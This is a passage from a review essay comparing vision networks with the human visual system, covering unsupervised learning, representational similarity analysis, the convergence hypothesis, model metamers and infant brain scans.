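|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 88 | 82 | 74 | 65 |
| Further back in object-responsive cortex | 84 | 91 | 47 | 41 |
| Further forward in object-responsive cortex | 94 | 87 | 32 | 28 |

The networks trained without labels resembled the ventral stream as closely as the one trained with them. In 56 of 60 comparisons they were better or not significantly worse, and after correction for multiple comparisons they were never significantly worse. Both kinds of network had the same design and were trained on the same pictures, so a network does not need labels to resemble the ventral stream this closely.

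However, the results differ between the two stimulus sets. With eight things that included animals as well as objects, both kinds of network came close to explaining all the explainable variation. With 72 inanimate objects, where the differences are finer, they explained only 32% and 28% of it in the most forward region. Although these scores are similar, both networks may be missing most of what that part of the brain does.

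Some of the best-known regions of the ventral stream each respond mainly to one category, such as faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Damage to these regions can leave a person unable to recognise faces, for example, but still able to recognise other things. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign of specialised modules, perhaps partly inborn. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for similar selectivity in a network built without such modules and trained without labels. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, a method that gives two altered views of a photograph similar vectors while making the numbers in each vector as independent of one another as possible. Then they ran the network on the pictures that neuroscientists use to locate these regions in people.

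In one late layer, 35.7% of the units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. An untrained network also had such units, 14.6% of that layer, but their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Prince and colleagues then switched off all the face units in the trained network and measured how often the correct ImageNet category was still among a readout's top five guesses. In the ten categories with the largest drops, accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Switching off the scene units instead raised accuracy in those categories by 2.4 points. When they switched off the same number of units at random, no particular categories were especially affected.

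Without the face units, recognition worsened most for categories including several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which are often pictured with people. Without the word units, it worsened for insects. "Face unit" therefore means only that a unit responds more to faces than to the other pictures in the test, and the unit may also help the network recognise other things. Still, the result for dogs counts in the network's favour, because the unsupervised models of 2014 had failed to group animal faces with human ones.

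Finally, Prince and colleagues used each group of units to predict the corresponding regions in eight people. On 515 new pictures, RSA scores for the main face, scene, body and word regions ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. A network trained only to recognise people's faces scored 0.16 on the main face region, compared with 0.47 for the face units of the general network. So this region, at least, looks more like part of a system that distinguishes all sorts of pictures than a device for telling people apart. An AlexNet trained with labels gave similar results to the one trained without them, and the researchers regard naming a thousand fine categories as a kind of contrast between images.

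Labels seem no more necessary outside object recognition than within it. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* describes an unsupervised network that predicted the responses of motion-sensitive neurons better than an earlier network trained with the true movements as labels. The two networks also differed in design and training data, so the lack of labels may not be why the newer one did better.

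The 2014 conclusion about labels has therefore not held up, although the measurements behind it have, because it generalized from a particular group of weak unsupervised models to unsupervised learning as a whole. The evidence so far concerns how a network can arrive at something like an adult's representation. Adults have had years of hearing things named, so brain scans of infants are more direct evidence of how people develop their representations.

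### Where a good score can come from

A high score shows that two systems treat many of the same pictures as alike, but they may do so for different reasons. Several results from these studies show how much of a brain score can come from something other than shared processing.

The 2014 comparison also tested the bare silhouettes of the pictured objects, with no network involved. The silhouettes scored 0.092 against human IT, better than five of the nine unsupervised representations. Against monkey IT they scored 0.168, while the best of the nine scored 0.182. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte point out that the human faces in their set all looked straight ahead and were about the same size, and that the living things tended to be rounder and more alike in colour. A model that responds only to roundness could therefore partly match a brain region that responds to animals.

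Researchers usually reply by showing that simple properties are not enough to explain the resemblance. Prince and colleagues tested two models of low-level image statistics and the category-preferring units of the untrained network, and all three accounted for almost none of the RSA structure in the brain regions they studied. This rules out some explanations for some pictures, but not a confound that nobody has thought to model. To rule that out, researchers would need pictures designed to separate the rival explanations, such as round tools and angular animals.

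With enough units and no restriction on the weights, a linear model can predict a brain response well from unsuitable units. Brain regions that respond to faces tend to respond weakly to scenes, so the model can predict a face region's response by putting negative weights on scene units. When Prince and colleagues used ordinary regression, every group of units, including the wrong ones, predicted the regions reasonably well. They therefore allowed only positive weights and penalised the use of many units. With these restrictions, the matching group was nearly always the best predictor.

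The researchers had picked both the units and the regions for responding to faces, but this selection alone does not explain the result. It does not determine how a face region distinguishes among 515 varied pictures, and face-preferring units picked in the same way from the untrained network could not predict those distinctions.

Untrained networks do much better in early visual areas. Konkle and Alvarez found that a network with random weights was competitive with the trained ones there, and partly so in the next region. Its responses to different pictures were nearly identical, but the small differences resembled those in the brain, and the fitting procedure magnified them. The result also depended on how the network rescales activity within each layer. Konkle and Alvarez take it as evidence of useful inductive biases in the architecture. Because an untrained network can match early visual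 areas well, a good match there is weak evidence that learning brings a network closer to the brain. Evidence for learning's effect has to come from the later regions, where trained networks clearly beat untrained ones, but where the scores for fine distinctions are lowest.

RSA can also hide this difference between coarse and fine structure. Suppose one network separates animals from vehicles but gets the similarities among animals wrong, while another gets both right. Both may correlate well with human data, because the large differences between animals and vehicles dominate the calculation. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, devised a stricter test. They took a large set of human similarity judgements covering 1,854 objects and had a program match the objects in the human data to those in the network without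 being told which corresponded. The program could use only the distances between objects within each set, much as one might match two unlabelled maps of the same country by the spacing of the towns.

For networks trained on unlabelled images alone, the program paired individual objects no better than chance, but it beat chance in matching objects to the right broad category, such as animal or vehicle. It did best with CLIP, a kind of network that learns to match pictures with their captions, pairing about 20% of objects correctly. The human data here are judgements, not brain activity, and people may well draw on words when they judge. Even so, the outcome resembles what Konkle and Alvarez found in the brain. In both cases, the match was good on broad divisions and much poorer within them.

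Researchers disagree on how the types of training rank overall. Takahashi and colleagues cite studies in which CLIP predicts fMRI data better than other networks do, and a large RSA study that found networks trained in all these ways about equally similar to human visual representations. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measures, since a lenient measure tends to give different networks similar scores.

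Konkle and Alvarez have an answer to much of this criticism. They treat their networks as existence proofs, which show what a learner could extract from pictures without categories, rather than as working models of the brain. Their argument does not require a shared mechanism, only that the learned representation contain the structure found in the brain. For broad divisions, it largely does. That argument would not justify studying the network in place of the brain, or assuming that the two will also agree on untested pictures.

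### The convergence argument

Networks trained with and without labels match the brain about equally well, perhaps because all good learners end up with the same representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, proposes that networks with different data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. A photograph of a heron and a sentence about one are both products of the same world, so a network that gets very good at pictures and another that gets very good at text might each recover the structure of that world. The main evidence is that as language models become more capable, their representations grow more similar to those of vision networks.

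A version of the idea was circulating in discussions of AI safety about a decade earlier. Kaj_Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that there may be one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data. An AI and a person might then arrive at similar concepts by different routes, and the AI would be less alien than people feared. A commenter argued further that the range of possible solutions narrows to one as learners approach the optimum. Kaj_Sotala replied that this would also require the same organisation to be best for living cells and digital computers, and evolution to have brought the brain close to it. Another commenter noted that the optimum depends on what one is optimising for. The large differences between how a masked autoencoder and a DINO network arrange the same photographs support this last point.

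To test for convergence, researchers give pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then compare the two representations. Some measures are global, based on the distances between all the items at once, and others are local. The best-known local measure is the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among its ten nearest in the other. An item with three shared neighbours scores 0.3.

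Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. One reason is width. If two networks have thousands of units each and the test has only about a thousand items, some of their activity will line up by chance, and adding units makes this worse. The problem badly affects global measures but hardly affects the neighbour count. Two unrelated networks tested on 1,024 items should share about 1% of their neighbours (10 in 1,023), however wide they are. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

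Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They scrambled which caption went with which picture, which destroys any real relation, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows how high a score can get by luck. They set a threshold that luck exceeds only about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

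Scores below the threshold count as zero. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. If a larger network raises the score to 0.46 and the threshold to 0.325, the corrected score is still 0.20, so the apparent gain was due to chance.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, centred kernel alignment, a common global measure, correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the networks matched more closely in which items were near each other, but not in how near they were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, who wrote about relations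 between things. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with networks trained on video, provided the video networks were large enough.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the global trend may disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues' correction treats the search for the best layers, so its disappearance does not show that global convergence is absent. They consider the question open. If they are right, the evidence supports shared neighbours but leaves global convergence unproven. Gröger and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they are more doubtful about global convergence.

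*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that, among newer networks, more capable language models still match vision networks better, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But a vision network and a language model match much less closely than two networks of the same type. Much of the agreement among vision networks must therefore come from something that text does not share, whether that is the pictures themselves or the way engineers train networks on them.

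The dependence on captions also weakens the inference that networks converge because they reflect the structure of the world. If a language model took its groupings from the people who wrote its text, a vision network that matches it is partly matching those people's groupings. Of the five families of vision networks that Gröger and colleagues tested, only the masked autoencoders and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels or captions. Their convergence with the language models is therefore more relevant to what a network can learn unaided.

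Some critics think the hypothesis is not yet definite enough to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that "the same representation" has no meaning until someone specifies which differences to ignore. If the units can be stretched and mixed freely, almost any two wide networks will match on a small enough set of items, so convergence becomes trivial. Networks of different design will generally not match if all distances must agree exactly. Checking whether items have the same neighbours in both networks is a standard between these extremes, but researchers have to justify that choice, and two networks that agree on one set of pictures may differ on another.

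Representations that converge may still not be accurate. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations grow alike but argues that they can't converge to reality, because reality is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds it more defensible to make the modest claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. This seems right, because learners that share data, assumptions and blind spots would grow alike even if they were all wrong in the same way. Lao showed that many learners trained on unlabelled images do share one such influence, people's choices of what to photograph.

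*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains what the hypothesis implies about human brains. If larger and more capable networks approach an ideal representation of the world, and brains have something like that representation too, then whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

For a while, vision research seemed to support this. *A deep learning model of dorsal and ventral visual streams for DVSD* recounts early studies in which networks that recognised objects better also predicted the activity of neurons better, so engineers could improve their brain models by improving recognition. This relation no longer holds. Slides by Lindsey, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, show the original correlation of 0.87 under a heading saying that better classification now leads to less brain-like representations.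 Slides are weak evidence, but Konkle and Alvarez report compatible results. Newer contrastive networks classified photographs better than theirs did but were no more brain-like. Their own networks, trained without labels, also matched the brain as well as a supervised network that was nearly 19 points better at classification.

Defenders of convergence can argue that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of a representation's quality, and that networks that improve on many tasks at once would keep becoming more like the brain. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The early correlation may also have arisen because it compared very poor models with decent ones. Almost any network that can tell a cat from a car resembles IT more than raw pixels do. Beyond that point, a network can gain accuracy by getting better at separating 90 breeds of dog and by discarding the dog's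 position and orientation, which an animal needs to know to catch or avoid the dog.

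## Whether networks perceive as people do

Perception shows in behaviour as well as in brain activity. For example, people judge which parts of a scene belong to one object, and they mistake some pictures for something else. A network produces no such judgements until researchers add a readout, or at least a rule, that turns its representation into an answer. Some of the agreement with people may therefore come from what the researchers add.

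### Grouping parts into objects

When a cat lies on a patterned sofa, people see where the cat ends without thinking about it. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, measured how easily people do this. They showed 72 students photographs with two flickering dots on them and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. One dot was always in the centre, where the students had to keep looking. The other was near or far, and on the same object or a different one. Each of the 255 photographs had four versions, which made 1,020 trials, and each student saw only one version of each photograph.

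The students were right 90% of the time, so their speed was more informative than their accuracy. They answered faster when both dots lay on the same object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. They were slower when the dots lay on parts with different textures, when a dot was near the object's edge, or when the scene contained several things of the same kind.

Adeli and colleagues trained a small readout to answer "same" or "different" from a network's representations of the two patches under the dots. They trained it on about 30,000 other pairs of dots, on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The table gives its accuracy on the students' trials, where guessing would be right half the time, and a score for how well each network predicted the students' reaction times. Transformers share DINO's patch-based design, and convolutional networks use an older design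 that slides small filters across the image.

| Network | Training | Large training set | Correct (%) | Reaction-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Unlabelled | Yes | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 transformer | Unlabelled | Yes | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional | Imitating DINOv3 | Yes | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Masked autoencoder | Unlabelled | No | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | Unlabelled | No | 76.5 | 0.71 |
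| Transformer | Labelled | Yes | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Transformer | Labelled | No | 70.6 | 0.59 |
| Convolutional | Labelled | Yes | 67.4 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional | Labelled | No | 60.0 | 0.47 |

DINOv3 leads the transformers trained with labels by about 20 points, but this overstates the effect of removing the labels, because DINOv3 also learned from far more images. The original DINO and the masked autoencoder are a fairer comparison because neither had a large training set. They beat the transformer trained with labels on a similarly limited set by 6 and 10 points. This smaller but still clear advantage fits the earlier finding that DINO outlines objects better than a network trained with labels does.

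For the reaction times, the researchers trained a second readout on the students' average times and tested it on held-out trials. DINOv3's predictions correlated with the students' times at only 0.35, but the times were noisy. When the researchers split the students into two halves, with about nine people per trial in each, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.42. Dividing 0.35 by 0.42 gives the score of 0.83, so DINOv3 predicts which pictures will slow people down nearly as well as nine other people do. It is further from a perfect model than 0.83 suggests, because the nine people's averages are noisy too. A model that knew the true averages would correlate with either half at roughly 0.65, the square root of 0.42.

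Both readouts learned from people, so their scores measure what a simple procedure can extract from a network's features, which may be more than the network separates on its own. Even the students had some instruction, because a tone sounded whenever they disagreed with the outlines. Adeli and colleagues therefore added a test without a readout. They calculated how similar the patch under the central dot was to every other patch in the photograph, and checked whether the most similar patches lay on the same object. Networks that did better on this test also predicted reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across all nine.

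The nine networks differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed this property directly. They retrained the last part of each labelled transformer to keep naming photographs while copying DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches. The transformers got no better at naming, but their reaction-time scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 in one and 0.70 in the other. Copying DINOv3's summary of the whole image made no difference. This is good evidence that DINOv3 resembles people on this task because it represents patches of the same object similarly. DINOv3's engineers had used tests on labelled pictures to decide how to protect these similarities, so human labels also had some influence on this result.

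### Judging which things are alike

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that belongs least with the others. Someone who picks the leaf from a lizard, a heron and a leaf implies that the lizard and the heron are the most alike. Researchers have collected about 4.7 million of these choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Takahashi and colleagues tried to match these human judgements with networks, object by object.

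A network can take the same test if researchers calculate the similarity of each pair of pictures and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Suppose a network's similarities are 0.7 for the lizard and the leaf, 0.5 for the lizard and the heron, and 0.2 for the heron and the leaf. The heron is then the odd one out. The network may have paired the lizard with the leaf because both are green, while most people would pair the lizard with the heron because both are animals.

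The odd-one-out task requires no words, but people can still use what they know about animals and plants. Chong, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images*, give some evidence that they do. They compared people's similarity ratings for 4,950 pairs of images with the responses that a model predicted for various parts of the brain. The ratings correlated better with late visual regions (0.36) than with early ones (0.28). Language models also correlated better with late regions, while vision networks correlated about equally with both, at 0.18. Chong and colleagues conclude that people's sense of similarity is grounded in meaning. Their evidence is limited to 100 images and to predicted brain activity, but the conclusion is plausible, and it implies that the odd-one-out task tests categories as well as perception.

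Contrastive learning requires much finer distinctions than people usually need. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, used very coarse distinctions instead. They ran about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through an existing network, found the direction in which its representations varied most, and split the photographs at the midpoint. Also splitting along the direction with the second-most variation gave four groups, and adding the third gave eight. When the existing network was CLIP, the first split roughly separated natural things from manufactured ones. Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to name only the group each photograph belonged to.

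Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare these networks with the odd-one-out choices. A network trained on eight groups from CLIP matched people better than the same design trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It also scored higher than every existing network they tried, including CLIP and DINOv3, though they did not test whether this lead was statistically significant. Networks trained on groups from CLIP with only 10,000 photographs still matched people better than one trained on 1,000 categories with about a million.

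The brain results were similar but less dramatic. Mehta and Bonner used fMRI scans of eight people and recordings from two macaques. Networks trained on as few as eight groups resembled the higher visual areas of both species at least as closely as the network trained on 1,000 categories did. But when the researchers made the groups from raw pixels, so that they reflected colour and the layout of light and dark, the trained networks resembled these areas less than an untrained network did.

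A label that picks one of eight groups carries only three bits of information, but the network that drew the boundaries had already learned a great deal, from captions in CLIP's case, and the new network benefits from that knowledge. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the size of a label does not limit the knowledge used to assign it, and the failure of the pixel groups supports this. Their main results therefore show that a few broad distinctions are enough to train a network that organises objects as people do, but they do not show that a learner could find those distinctions by itself.

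The researchers partly addressed this problem by taking the groups from other sources. Eight groups defined by hand (natural or manufactured, small or large, indoor or outdoor) did as well as 1,000 categories on the human brain data and better on the similarity judgements, though not quite as well as CLIP's groups. Groups from the WordNet dictionary needed at least ten classes to beat the 1,000 categories on similarity and 57 to beat them on the brain data. People supplied both sets, so groups taken from DINOv3 are more relevant to unsupervised learning. Networks trained with eight or more of these groups also beat the 1,000 categories on similarity. An unsupervised network can therefore supply useful broad divisions, at least when it has learned from pictures as carefully selected as DINOv3's were.

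The scoring also favours coarse training, because broad divisions dominate RSA scores. Mehta and Bonner report that eight-group training improved the match for 82% of individual objects. But they calculated each object's score from its similarity to all the others, so most of a gorilla's score still comes from its being unlike engines and asparagus. That score doesn't establish whether the network represents gorillas and chimpanzees correctly, and the researchers accept that recognising things in detail takes further learning.

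*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested broad and fine similarity separately, using three kinds of odd-one-out question. Each question used three things of broadly different kinds, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. A network's answer counted as right if it agreed with most people's, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

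On the last kind of question, most networks trained with labels or captions agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (89% of the time). They did much worse on broad questions. One network trained with labels scored 36%, barely better than guessing. DINOv2, trained without labels, was the best at 57%, not far below the 62% agreement among people. On questions within a category, most networks scored between 46% and 58%, against about 66% for people. So a network that reliably separates dogs from fish may still not represent a dog and a fish as more alike than a dog and a chair.

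To correct the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues then took one large network and fitted a linear transformation, which stretches and mixes its existing features, to the odd-one-out data. They used this adjusted network to answer ten million new questions about ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce the answers. All of the corrected networks scored between 66% and 69% on broad questions. They could exceed the agreement among people because the right answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Their uncertainty also became more human. Its correlation with how long people took over broad questions rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

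A linear transformation can't add information, so the first network must already have contained much of what it needed to match people's answers, but given it too little weight. Another network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, and the correction moved them towards other animals. The original placement may not have been a perceptual error, since a green lizard does look rather like a leaf. The correction taught the networks how people weigh appearance against kind, which their earlier training had not done. The networks also ignore context, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note, so they would give the fisherman and the biologist the same answer about the dolphin.

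### Making the same mistakes

Two observers can each name 80% of a set of pictures correctly and fail on completely different ones. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far their mistakes fall on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A network and a person agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of the pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80% of the pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. κ is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

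Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, applied this measure to eight contrastive networks and 24 networks trained with labels. The pictures included silhouettes and line drawings, which are hard enough to cause mistakes. People's mistakes agreed with one another's at an average κ of 0.32. The networks' mistakes agreed much more with one another's than with people's, and training without labels did not change this. When photographs contained heavy noise, the networks gave the same answer to almost everything, "knife" for one trained with labels and "clock" for three trained without, while people spread their mistakes fairly evenly across the categories.

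In the 2020 results, all eight networks trained without labels used the same convolutional design and a contrastive loss, so those results are weak evidence about newer networks such as DINO and masked autoencoders. The readouts that named the pictures were trained on ImageNet's labels, as the supervised networks were, which might explain some of the shared mistakes. Human agreement is also not fixed at 0.32. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that people's agreement with one another often rises as pictures become moderately distorted, then falls with further distortion.

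Other unsupervised networks have reproduced particular human errors. Geirhos and colleagues cite Lotter and colleagues (2020), whose network learned to predict the next frame of a video and showed some human visual illusions. They also cite Storrs and Fleming (2020), who found that an unsupervised network accounted for patterns in how people judge how glossy surfaces are.

Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks*, found that a network trained with SimCLR confuses much the same categories as people do. They trained it on photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, then gave it ten examples from each of ten new categories. They assigned each test picture to the category whose average representation was nearest. Across the network's layers, its pattern of confusions correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with that of 2,750 people who had sorted the same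 kinds of picture. For a network trained with labels, the correlation was as high in the deeper layers but lower in the early ones.

Untrained networks reached 0.5 to 0.65 on this measure, so a good part of the agreement needs no learning. Almost any system will confuse cats with dogs and cars with trucks in very small pictures. Confusing the same categories is also easier than failing on the same pictures. A person and a network might each mistake one cat in twenty for a dog, but never the same cat. Kataoka and colleagues compared only which categories were confused. Their findings are compatible with those of Geirhos and colleagues, who found odd confusions between categories mainly when they added heavy noise.

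The two-dot experiment gives better evidence about individual pictures because its reaction times are for particular photographs. DINOv3, a much newer network than those of 2020, predicted which photographs people would find hard to divide into objects. This is agreement about single pictures, though it concerns difficulty in dividing a scene rather than mistakes in naming it.

### Texture, shape and colour

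The networks may make unusual mistakes because they rely on different cues than people do. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answer "cat". Most of the contrastive networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested favoured the texture, as networks trained with labels did. SimCLR did so less strongly, choosing the texture in 58% to 61% of cases, about as often as one of the networks trained with labels (61%).

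SimCLR also handled several kinds of noise better than the other networks. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to its contrastive loss or its altered training pictures. They cite Hermann and colleagues, who found that altering the pictures affects a network's preference for shape more than the architecture or the training objective does. If so, distorting colours and blurring photographs trains the network to rely less on surface appearance, much as it trains the network to group cars of different colours.

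Newer networks seem to rely less on texture alone. Adeli and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Doshi and colleagues used "visual anagrams", in which the same pieces form different objects depending on their arrangement. Transformers trained without labels were highly sensitive to the arrangement, which a network using only local texture could not detect. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that networks get better at joining fragments into a contour as the networks and their training sets grow, and that the strongest networks approach human performance.

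Researchers who compare shape perception in people and networks also have to choose which layer of a network to test. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks with various designs and training methods can match people well, but at different depths. The convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on pictures with captions matched them best in their middle layers. A good match therefore shows that some layer of the network contains human-like information about shape, though the network's final output may depend on other information.

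Colour offers a more basic comparison, because vision scientists have measured the smallest differences people can notice. On a chart of colours, the shades that people can't tell from a given one form an ellipse whose size and direction vary across the chart. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, looked for the same ellipses in more than 50 networks. For each reference colour, they sampled 500 nearby colours, half of them inside the human ellipse, and found the 250 that a network represented as most similar to the reference. They scored the network by dividing the number of colours in both this set and the human ellipse by the number in either. The best network scored about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match.

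Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce human-like colour thresholds. But the score is hard to interpret. A network that picked 250 of the 500 colours at random would get about 125 right. Its picks and the correct colours would together contain 375 colours, and dividing 125 by 375 gives a score of 0.33. Every network would then be worse than chance, although the researchers' maps show that the networks' regions often point the same way as the human ellipses, so the description of the procedure may be incomplete.

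The ranking of the networks may be more reliable than their scores. Networks trained without labels generally did better than those trained with them, perhaps because training without labels preserves more low-level detail. However, only six of the networks were trained without labels, and the best network overall had learned from pictures paired with text. VGG16, an old network trained with labels, remained competitive with much larger modern ones, so size alone does not seem to help.

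### Images that only the network recognises

A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks exactly like the yellow of a single wavelength. Both have the same effect on the receptors in the eye, so the brain cannot recover the difference. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, and networks have them too. If a unit adds the brightness of two pixels, values of 3 and 5 give the same result as 8 and 0, and any unit that depends only on this sum will respond identically to both pairs.

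Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for entire networks. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activity at one layer. Then they ran an image of random noise through the same network, calculated which small change to each pixel would bring the activity at that layer closer to the recorded pattern, and made those changes. They repeated this process many times. Unlike in training, the network's weights stayed fixed and the image changed.

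Once the activity at one layer matches, all later layers match too, since they depend only on that layer's activity. Earlier layers can still differ, so the new image need not look like the photograph. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network's activity for it and for the original photograph matched far more closely than its activity for two random photographs, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same category. For networks trained without labels, they added a readout to assign the categories.

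They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people also ignore for recognition, people should recognise its metamers. People mostly recognised metamers made from early layers, which tend to keep nearly everything in the photograph. They did worse with metamers from deeper layers, and with those from the deepest layers they were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, though the network classified them as well as it did the original photographs. This happened with all ten label-trained vision networks in the main tests, and Feather and colleagues report the same failure in networks trained without labels.

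The test is fairly lenient, because people only had to put the metamer in the right one of 16 categories, even if they could tell it apart from the photograph. People also tend to recognise things from a slight resemblance, as when they see faces in everyday objects. When the researchers generated the images differently, the images looked different, but people still could not recognise them.

The experiment shows that a network responds to some images as it does to a photograph of a cat, even though people see no cat in them. The procedure searches for such strange images, but they are not the network's only metamers, since the original photograph also produces the required activity. The experiment does not show how common the strange images are or whether anyone would meet one outside a laboratory. These limits are a good reason to keep trusting a network on ordinary photographs, but the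 result still counts against the claim that the network recognises them in the way people do.

Metamers show why agreement on ordinary images can mislead. In photographs, a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur, whiskers and a certain kind of background, so a network and a person relying on different features will give the same answers, and may even have similar patterns of activity. Four of the first five networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, yet people could not recognise the metamers generated from their late layers. The two-dot and odd-one-out studies also used natural photographs, so they would not have detected this kind of difference.

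Some changes to training and design made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural pictures. These changes did not always improve predictions of brain activity, so the two tests measure different things. Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks recognised them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. This limits the convergence argument, because networks that place the same photographs close together may still treat very different images as equivalent to those photographs.

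*MAME*, a later study, used feedback from people to guide the search for metamers. It found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but differed in low-level processing. Feather and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, since their metamers became unrecognisable to people at late layers. The results may be compatible, because the two methods explore different images. A network could respond to some high-level changes that people notice while ignoring many others that matter to them.

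Nobody can yet run the test in the other direction, by recording all the activity at one stage of a person's visual system and adjusting an image until it produces the same activity. Networks might fail to recognise many of the resulting images, and the existing experiments do not test for this kind of disagreement.

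## Learning from what a child sees

The comparisons so far have mostly involved adults, but babies are a better test of the claim that networks and people both learn without a teacher. The claim requires that babies learn to see by picking up regularities in what reaches their eyes, and that a network can learn something similar from the same input.

Psychologists call this statistical learning, and word learning is a simple example. Suppose a child hears "banana" many times over a few weeks. On any one occasion the word could refer to the bowl, the table or the colour yellow, but the fruit is there more often than anything else. A child who keeps a rough tally can work out the meaning without anyone pointing. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory experiments in which adults and children learn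 words this way, but they describe the evidence from everyday life as more mixed. Children in these experiments can already tell a banana from a bowl, so the results don't show that they learned to see through statistics.

### Categories at two months

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake babies with fMRI to find out what they represent before they can talk or reach for things. They scanned 130 babies at two months and 65 at nine months. After discarding recordings with too much movement, they had data from 101 at two months and 44 at nine months. The babies spent about ten minutes watching pictures that grew larger, as if approaching. The pictures showed 12 kinds of thing, including cats, crabs, rubber ducks, trees, towels and shopping trolleys, with three examples of each from different viewpoints. The researchers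 left out faces because people may have specialised brain mechanisms for them.

Using RSA, they found that pictures of the same kind produced similar activity in the late areas of the ventral stream, even at two months and after they controlled for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the things pictured. The table shows how well the pattern of similarities in these areas correlated with two broad divisions and with the pattern in 17 adults.

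| Correlation in late ventral areas | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| With animate against inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With large against small inanimate things | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| With the adults' pattern | 0.58 | 0.65 | |

Babies do not show these divisions in what they choose to look at until about ten months, so their brains seem to make the distinctions long before their behaviour shows them. Unexpectedly, a region on the side of the brain that responds to objects in adults had no consistent pattern at two months, even though it comes before the late ventral areas in the usual account of visual processing. The signal there was about as clean as in early visual areas, so poor recordings do not explain the lack of a pattern. Vision therefore doesn't seem to mature one stage at a time, from edges up to objects.

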